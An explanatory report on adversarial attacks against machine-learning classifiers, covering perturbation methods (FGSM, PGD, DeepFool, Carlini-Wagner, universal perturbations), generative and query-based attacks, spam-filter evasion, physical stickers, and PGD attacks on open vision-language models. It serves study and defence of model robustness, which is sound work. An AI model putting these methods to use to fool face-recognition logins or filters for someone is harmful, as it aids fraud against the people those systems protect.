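# Discriminative and generative adversarial attacks on machine-learning models

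## What are discriminative and generative adversarial attacks?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model give wrong answers or leak information by exploiting the way it learned from data. The model under attack, called the target model, is usually a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. An attacker can alter an existing input until the target model mislabels it. An attacker can also train a second model on the target model's responses and use that second model to produce the attacking inputs.

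In a *discriminative attack*, or perturbation attack, the attacker searches for a change to an existing input that moves it across the target model's boundary between two labels. Suppose a login system identifies people by their faces. A classifier uses a camera photograph to compute a score for each registered user, and the system opens Alice's account if her score is the highest and clears a threshold. To get into that account, an attacker can start from a photograph of her own face, work out which pixels affect Alice's score, change them slightly to raise it, and repeat this until the system admits her. Anyone who looked at the altered photograph would still recognise the attacker.

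The attacker could instead train a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a face. She runs the generated faces through the login system and adjusts the generator to raise Alice's score. If this succeeds, the generator produces faces that the system accepts as Alice, without using a photograph of the attacker. In a *generative attack* like this one, a second model learns from the target's responses or internal calculations and produces the attacking inputs.

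The two attacks also differ in what counts as an error. An input's true label is the correct one, based on human judgment or the facts. An altered photograph of the attacker keeps its true label, so the system is clearly wrong to label it Alice. A generated face may belong to nobody, and it may look so much like Alice that a person would also accept it as her. In that case the classifier's label is reasonable, and the weakness is that the system accepts a picture as proof of identity. A lookalike input is a generated input that a person would also mistake for a particular individual or a real member of a class.

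Attacks on real face-recognition systems are often cruder than either method. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an early research attack in which printed eyeglass frames let the wearer evade recognition or impersonate someone else. It also reports that ID.me, an identity-checking service for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes, or showed images and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. The attempts are not broken down by method, and a deepfake is a generative attack in the sense above only if its maker used the target's responses to produce it.

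### How a classifier assigns a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, with one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. It computes a score fⁱ(x) for each class i and outputs the class with the highest score as the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie, and the label changes from one side of it to the other.

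Scores are more useful to an attacker than labels because they can show whether a single change to her photograph helped. The label may stay the same through many changes before it flips, but one change may raise Alice's score from 0.02 to 0.05.

The gradient is even more useful. It is a list with one entry per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which a score changes as that pixel changes. If the entry for a pixel is 3, then raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Developers use similar gradients to train neural networks, computing how to change the network's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) while the training images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes how to change the image, which gives a direction for every pixel in one calculation.

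### How large a change is

A discriminative attack needs a limit on the change, because an attacker who may alter everything can simply replace her photograph with Alice's. The change itself, the perturbation, is a list δ as long as x, and the attacking input is x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest δ that the attacker may use. To compare δ with ε, researchers reduce the list to a single number, its norm. Two norms are especially common:

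- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number in the list: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The choice of norm greatly affects which changes an attack can make. Suppose a greyscale image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Turning a single black pixel white also gives an L2 norm of 1, but its L-infinity norm is 1, a hundred times higher. A small L-infinity budget therefore allows a faint change across the whole image but not a conspicuous dot.

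Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting a finely patterned image sideways by one pixel can produce a change with a large L2 norm, though hardly anyone would see the difference. Printed eyeglass frames greatly alter a small part of a photograph, and an observer sees them without suspecting anything.

### How a generator learns to produce images

The best-known way to train a generator is with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a latent code z, a list of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph from the training set.

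Training alternates between the two networks. In one step the developer shows D a batch of real and generated images and adjusts its parameters so that real images get higher probabilities and generated images lower ones. In the other step the developer leaves D alone and adjusts G so that D(G(z)) rises. The gradient of D's output shows how each pixel of the generated image should change, and the calculation carries that information back to the parameters of G. The original training objective is:

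min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real images x in the left-hand term and over random codes z in the right-hand term. Vassilev and colleagues define a GAN as a zero-sum game, in which one network's gain is the other's loss, that generates new data with the same statistics as the training set. After training, G can generate images without D. Each new latent code gives a new image, and similar codes tend to give similar images. An attacker can therefore search among realistic faces by varying a few hundred numbers in the code, whereas a search over pixels would mostly produce noise.

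The adversary in an adversarial example is a person who wants a deployed model to fail, whereas the adversaries in a generative adversarial network (GAN) are two parts of one training procedure, both owned by the developer. Training a GAN is therefore not in itself an attack. A studio might train one to draw faces for a video game, for example. A GAN becomes part of an attack when someone adds the target model to the training, for instance by also adjusting the generator, G, to raise the target's score for Alice.

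A diffusion model produces images by removing noise. During training, a forward process adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse this process. Given a noisy image and the step number, it estimates the noise so that the program can subtract some of it. To make a new image, a sampling procedure starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Rough shapes appear before fine detail. An attacker can interfere at each sampling step and nudge the unfinished image towards one that the target model will mislabel.

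### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Without one, a claim that an attack works means little, because an attack that needs a copy of the login software poses a different danger from one that needs only a camera and time.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of security they violate. An integrity attack makes the model produce the output that the attacker wants, as when the login system admits the wrong person. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data, such as what Alice's photographs look like, or about the model, such as its parameters. An availability attack stops other people from using the system. Discriminative and generative attacks mostly serve integrity and privacy goals and take place after training, when the model is in use. Poisoning attacks,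 which corrupt the training data or the model during training, are a separate subject.

Integrity attacks can be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as making a face-recognition system identify her as Alice. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. For example, someone banned from a shop only needs its camera system not to recognise him.

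For the attacker's knowledge, NIST uses three grades:

- *White-box*: the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the parameters. She can compute exact gradients.
- *Gray-box*: she knows part of it. She may have the architecture without the parameters, or the parameters without the training data.
- *Black-box*: she knows little or nothing about how the model works.

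Few outsiders have white-box knowledge of a commercial system. Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for studying white-box attacks anyway, which is that these attacks test a system against the worst case, and a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know about it offers weak protection. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these use the same interface as ordinary customers.

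An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to it. An attacker with query access can submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be full scores or only a label. Many black-box attackers have only this access. An attacker without query access can train a substitute model that imitates the target and prepare the attack on the substitute. Attacks prepared this way often work on the target too, a tendency researchers call transferability.

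### Other names for the same attacks

Researchers have not settled on "discriminative" and "generative" as a pair of names for attacks. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker achieves, so one category can include both discriminative and generative attacks. The table shows where four attacks on the face login would fall.

| Attack on the login system | Method | NIST's category | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
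| Alter the attacker's photograph until the system accepts it as Alice | Discriminative | Evasion | Integrity |
| Train a generator whose faces the system accepts as Alice | Generative | Evasion | Integrity |
| Train a copy of the system on its answers, to prepare further attacks | Generative | Model extraction | Privacy |
| Train a generator to reveal what Alice's training photographs look like | Generative | Data reconstruction | Privacy |

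The fit is imperfect. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion as modifying a test sample, which describes the altered photograph well but a face made from random numbers less well. Their real-world examples go beyond this definition, since they also count the masks and deepfakes in the ID.me case as evasion. They also note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who has copied a model can treat it as a white box.

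*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) offers a closer match by dividing attacks into optimization-based and generation-based methods. An optimization-based attack computes a perturbation directly for each input, using one or more substitute models but no generative model. A generation-based attack uses a generative model to make adversarial examples. The survey writes an adversarial example as x + δ in both cases, so a trained generator can produce the same kind of small perturbation as a direct search.

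In this report, "discriminative" and "generative" describe the attacker's method. An attack that trains a generator to output small perturbations is therefore generative, even if the altered image is indistinguishable from one produced by a discriminative attack.

The names describe the attacker's method, not the target. They are likely to cause confusion because "discriminative" is also a standard term for a type of model. Vassilev and colleagues call most predictive models discriminative, meaning that they learn only a decision boundary. The face login is one of these models, and an attacker can use either method against it. In a generative attack on a classifier, the generative model belongs to the attacker, whereas in "attacks on generative AI" the target is itself a generative model, such as a chatbot. NIST gives attacks on generative AI a separate taxonomy, which includes jailbreaks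 (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and instructions hidden in documents that the model reads.

### Both methods in the spam filters of 2004

Both ideas are older than GANs and diffusion models. Spammers in the early 2000s faced Bayesian filters, which learn from past mail how strongly each word points to spam. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that spammers could get past such a filter in only two ways, by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones.

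A year later Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out how a spammer should choose the words. They studied naive Bayes, a filter that treats each word as independent evidence. Its score for a message x is a sum:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Each term in the sum on the right is the contribution of one feature xᵢ, such as the presence or absence of a particular word. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows these numbers can compute how far the message's total is above the threshold and how much each possible edit would lower it. Suppose a filter for a linguistics mailing list gives a message a total that is 5 above the threshold, and that adding "syntax" lowers the total by 2.2, "grammar" by 1.6 and "dissertation" by 1.4.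 Adding all three words lowers it by 5.2, so the message gets through.

When edits carry different penalties, finding the set that gets past the filter with the lowest total penalty is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly. Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates the answer as closely as the user wants. When every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer can add the most effective words first. This is a discriminative attack because it starts with an existing input and searches, within a limit on the change, for the smallest change that moves the input across a decision boundary.

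They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages got through when the filter's designer rated blocking a legitimate message ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer may do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
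| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

As a remedy, the paper proposed an adversary-aware filter that computes how likely each incoming message is to be a disguised version of some other spam. The filter depends on the strong assumption that the spammer and the filter's designer know each other's costs and that the spammer knows the original filter completely. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker can learn about a filter from outside. The mailing list probably made the spammer's task easier too, since words from a specialised subject are unusually strong evidence of legitimate mail.

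Dalvi and colleagues themselves relaxed the assumption in one experiment with many rounds. After each round, the spammer trained his own naive Bayes filter on the real filter's outputs and chose the next round's words to beat this copy, which would now be called a substitute model. When the spammer attacked by adding words, the contest never stabilized. The words he added in one round came to look like signs of spam, so he dropped them, and after a round without them they looked innocent again.

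*spam classification breaker* (Graham-Cumming, 2004), a mailing-list post, describes an attack that works entirely by learning from the target filter's responses. Graham-Cumming had shown the technique at the MIT Spam Conference in January of that year. The attacker sends the target filter many messages padded with different words, and a second filter learns from the results which words get a message through. The correspondent he was answering estimated that this would take 10,000 emails and suggested an easier method, which was to collect words from web pages and archived posts where the victim's address appears. Graham-Cumming had tried this on his own address. About 40% of the uncommon words he found were "pure ham", meaning his filter took them as firm evidence of legitimate mail, but the method worked less well than learning from the filter's responses. He gave no figures for the comparison,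 which covered only one person's mail. The reason he gave for the filter's weakness applies to any naive Bayes filter, which will "accept a hammy word no matter where it appears".

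## How does a perturbation attack push an input to the wrong label?

An attacker who wants a target model to mislabel a photograph x, whose true label is y, can state her problem in two ways. In one, she fixes the perturbation budget ε in advance and looks for the most damaging change that fits within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, the measure of error that developers reduce when they train a model. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the true label. It is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, 0.69 when p is one half, and grows without limit as p approaches 0. In the other version, the attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

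minimise ‖δ‖, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the first version, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the second. The first suits tests at a stated budget, because a tester can measure the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of images it still labels correctly under attack. The second gives each image's distance to the decision boundary. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the desired label, such as Alice, instead of raising the loss for the true one. Every brightness value must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result is no longer an image.

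### A linear example with 784 pixels

The simplest target is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a classifier distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in greyscale images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b, and it computes the probability that the digit is a 3 as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The decision boundary is at s = 0. Suppose every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and a particular 3 has a score of 2, which gives p = 0.88.

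The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. This assumes each pixel is grey enough to move either way. Changing one pixel lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but changing all 784 lowers it by 3.92, to −1.92. The probability of a 3 falls to 0.13, and the classifier now labels the image a 7.

If she tosses a coin for the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel out. The score typically moves by about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, and the label stays the same. Both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, and a person would see faint grain in both.

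She can also compute the smallest change that reaches the boundary, using the formulas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give for a linear classifier. The smallest L-infinity change is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 2/39.2 ≈ 0.051. The smallest L2 change is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights, 2/1.4 ≈ 1.43. In this example, both are the same perturbation because all the weights have the same absolute value. With unequal weights, the smallest L2 change would concentrate on the heavily weighted pixels.

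An attacker can move the score further on a larger image without changing any pixel more. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, a change of 0.1 per pixel would move the score by 15.68 if she follows the signs of the weights, and by about 0.28 if she picks signs at random. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, changing each pixel by at most ε can move the score by εmn. When they attacked a linear classifier of 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

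### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its gradient gives a linear approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies that approximation to the whole budget and takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker needs one gradient calculation per image.

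Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, a deep network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily after a change of this size. For a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave. This ε is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

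They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, but these networks still mislabelled between 86% and 90% of the FGSM images. As in the linear example, random changes almost never point in the direction of the attack, so a network can train on many of them without learning to resist it.

The method's weakness is that it takes only one step. The gradient describes the loss only near x, so a long step can land where the loss has stopped rising. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that FGSM produced error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, so making the budget sixteen times larger helped the attacker very little.

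### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends the same budget in small steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Bring any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
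4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then start again from another random point if time allows.

FGSM alone, at ε = 0.3, cut the accuracy of one ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, which leaves little room to show how much more steps add. Mądry and colleagues therefore compared attacks on networks they had trained to resist them. One such network classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 87.3% accuracy. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, FGSM cut that to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%.

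An attack that increases the loss step by step may get stuck at a low local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but with almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture depends on the gradients being informative, which they were not in several later defences.

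### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

FGSM and PGD use up a budget, and they may change an image far more than necessary. DeepFool looks for the smallest change. It uses the exact solution for a linear classifier, which is to move straight towards the boundary, and applies it to a linear approximation of the network. For a classifier with two labels and a single score f, the step is:

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

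Because the network is not linear, this step usually misses the boundary. The attacker then makes a new linear approximation at the new point and steps again, repeating until the label changes. Finally, she enlarges the total change by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary instead of landing exactly on it. If there are more than two labels, she estimates the distance to the boundary with each other label and steps toward the nearest one.

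Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's L2 norm as a share of the image's own. On GoogLeNet, the average was 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because FGSM is an L-infinity method and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On a CIFAR-10 network, an earlier attack that also searched for small L2 changes averaged 2.4% to DeepFool's 2.3%, but it took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool.

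### Distance and label in one objective: the Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool accepts any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted small changes that lead to a label of the attacker's choice, t. They folded the condition on the label into the quantity to minimise:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − fᵗ(x′), −κ)

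The function g measures how far fᵗ, the score for the target label, is below the highest score among the other labels. With κ = 0, g reaches 0 as soon as fᵗ is the highest score, and from then on the attack minimizes only the distance. A larger κ makes the search continue until fᵗ exceeds every other score by a margin of κ, so the model makes the error with more confidence.

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the attack never crosses the boundary, and if it is too large, the attack crosses with a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value for each image by binary search. To keep brightness values valid, they write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number w, and search over w instead of the pixel values.

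Their most important choice was to use the raw scores in g. Most attackers had used the cross-entropy, which depends on probabilities. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(fⁱ)/Σ exp(fʲ). If the true label leads its only rival by 10, the rival's probability is about 0.00005, and the gradient of the loss shrinks by the same factor. Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the lead to 1,000. The labels do not change, but the computer rounds both the rival's probability and the gradient to 0, so the gradient no longer shows the attacker how to change the input.

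Defensive distillation owed its success as a defence to this effect. It trains a second network on softened probabilities from a first, and its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it had inflated the network's scores. The average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482, and the gradients were rounded to zero. When Carlini and Wagner used g in place of the cross-entropy, their attack succeeded on every image.

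On undefended networks, the new attack's advantage is mainly in targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong label. When any wrong label would do, FGSM, an iterative version of it and the new attack all fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a change of about 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255. The table gives the results for targeted attacks, with the average L-infinity size of the successful changes.

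| Attack | Random target label | Least likely target label |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.064 (2% succeed) | – (0% succeed) |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The L2 version ran between ten and a hundred times slower than most earlier attacks, although no image took more than a few minutes. The delay matters little to someone who wants to get one photograph past a login system, but it adds up for a researcher who has to attack thousands of images.

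### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single list v that an attacker can add to almost any image. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, sets out two conditions: the norm of v must stay within a budget, and v must change the label of at least a stated share of images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and others built the first universal perturbations from small DeepFool-style steps. The attacker starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever adding v doesn't change an image's label, she finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the boundary, adds it to v, and shrinks v back within the size limit. She repeats the pass until v fools the model on enough of the sample. According to the 2018 survey of attacks in computer vision, perturbations with 4% of an image's norm changed the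 labels of about 80% or more of images.

The attacker computes a universal perturbation v beforehand and needs no gradient or further computation during the attack, which makes it useful against a live video feed, for example. The existence of universal perturbations also shows that the target model's weak directions around different images have something in common, since otherwise no single v could work on most of them.

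### AutoAttack and the problem of weak tests

An attack that fails may mean that the model is robust or that the attacker did a poor job. For years, researchers who proposed defences mostly tested them with PGD, choosing the step size and the number of steps themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size, to the vanishing gradient of the cross-entropy, and to the habit of relying on one kind of attack. Their answer, AutoAttack, has become a standard test. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

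- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the true label's score and its best rival's, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves the ratio as it was, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient.
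- FAB, which searches for the smallest change, as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so still works on models whose gradients are useless.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10% lower. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. Even a good score is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, since a different attack might succeed on images that these four failed to change enough to fool the model.

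### Why small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear example explained why perturbation attacks work. Developers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and a nearly linear function of thousands of pixels adds up thousands of tiny changes. Earlier researchers had blamed extreme non-linearity. The success of FGSM, which assumes a linear loss, was evidence for Goodfellow and colleagues' view.

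*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave linearly between an image and its adversarial version. Many networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner had earlier measured the target label's score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible because the score can rise at a steady rate along a path that crosses many boundaries. Approximate linearity can therefore still explain how small changes add up, but not why networks learn weights that leave them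 so vulnerable.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an answer to that question. In their account, images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice and that a small change can reverse. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so networks learn these along with ears and tails. Formally, a feature f is a function that turns an image into a number. For two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, it is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

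- useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
- robustly useful: E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature. To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another label, say "cat".
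2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier label the image "cat". To a person it is still a dog.
3. Store it in the new training set under the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh classifier on this set and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

Every label in the new set looks wrong to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should do no better than guessing. The table shows how it performed on CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

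| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the training labels follow a fixed rule, which might label every dog "cat". A classifier that learned what dogs look like would then call the dogs in the test set cats and score below chance. The actual classifier was right 43.7% of the time with ten classes, so it must have relied heavily on what the perturbations added.

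Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features used by a robust network. A classifier given only ordinary training on these images resisted attack fairly well. When they used an ordinary network to choose the features, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The theory may also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar non-robust features.

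Critics have mostly disputed how widely the claim applies. Ilyas and colleagues record two early objections. Gabriel Goh found that some ordinary, visible features leak into the randomly relabelled set, although they account for only a small part of the accuracy. This objection applies less to the fixed-rule set, where visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and from which a new classifier learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. So at least some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

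Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which reported the original experiment, describes them as incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small pieces of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which a perturbation can easily imitate or erase. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that they are much less useful to models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. This suggests that they are partly a product of training on labels, not just a property of photographs. The original experiment still shows that, for ordinary classifiers, a perturbation can carry real information about the label.

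### Stop signs and a printed turtle

When a model gets its input from a camera, an attacker can change the object but not the pixel values directly. The camera photographs the object from a distance, at an angle and in light that she does not control, so a faint pattern that works in a digital file may vanish in the photograph.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a method for this, Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker lists the conditions she expects, such as rotations, distances and lighting, and looks for one altered object x′ that works on average over all of them:

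maximise E[log p(target label | t(x′))] over random conditions t, subject to a limit on the average visible change

At each step, the attacker draws a random set of conditions, computes how the object would look under each, and averages the gradients. For a solid object, the conditions include how the 3D model is rendered as a picture. The gradient passes back through the renderer to the surface colours, and the attacker prints the object after the search ends. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the best-known result, a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

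*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) applied a similar idea to a real stop sign by adding black and white stickers in a pattern computed to work under different viewing conditions. The target classifier gave the intended label, a speed limit sign, in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. The stickers are visible but look much like ordinary vandalism.

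*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon followed as a reply. A classifier only has to name a sign that already fills its picture, while a detector also has to find the sign in a whole street scene and sees it at many sizes as the car approaches. The stickers had been designed for a classifier, and the 84.8% measures that classifier, not a car's complete vision system. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) instead put a sticker with faint dots on the camera lens, so the attacker did not have to touch the sign.

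### How more recent models fare

Undefended image classifiers remain easy to fool. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked eight versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. One learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, and the other seven were self-supervised, meaning they first learned from the photographs without labels. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for three of the eight, with accuracy under attack averaged over all the attacks in the study.

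| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 76.1% | 34.5% |
| MoCoV3 (self-supervised) | 74.6% | 40.5% |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 68.9% | 32.1% |

These averages understate the danger because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. They also combine universal perturbations with perturbations computed separately for each image. MoCoV3, the most robust of the eight models, kept 48% accuracy under universal perturbations but only 34% under the image-specific ones. The model trained on labels lost half its accuracy even to universal perturbations. On the harder task of labeling every pixel of a scene, all eight models lost about three quarters of their score, and self-supervised training hardly helped.

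Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text, have the same weakness. The attacker computes the loss on the correct answer and passes the gradient back through the language model to the pixels. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used untargeted PGD in this way on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, with questions about everyday photographs from a standard dataset. Both models became less accurate under attack. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on clean images, but its accuracy fell less, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

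Both models are small and well behind the leading systems of 2026. Their developers publish the parameters, which allowed Fox and colleagues to compute gradients. An attacker cannot run PGD directly on a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

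## What can an attacker learn by querying a model it cannot see inside?

An attacker can send images to a commercial model and read its answers without having access to its parameters. A few thousand answers may be enough to find an adversarial perturbation for one photograph. The attacker can also use the answers to train a substitute model, then prepare attacks on the substitute without querying the original again. With millions of answers and a generator to produce the inputs, the attacker can build a copy that is almost as accurate as the original. Queries are the main constraint in each case, because providers charge for them, limit how many a customer may send, and can block accounts that behave suspiciously.

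### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attack needs the target model's scores or probabilities, not just its label. The attacker can estimate any entry of the gradient by raising one pixel slightly, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the two results:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, h is a small number, and eᵢ is a list with 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. Each entry of the gradient takes two queries, so one gradient for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels takes 1,568 queries, and twenty steps of PGD would take 31,360. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 brightness values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries.

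*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate in the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack needs raw scores, but a service that reports confidence usually returns probabilities, so ZOO works with their logarithms. Under the softmax function, log pᵢ − log pₜ equals fᵢ − fₜ, the difference in raw scores that the attack needs, so the substitution introduces only rounding error.

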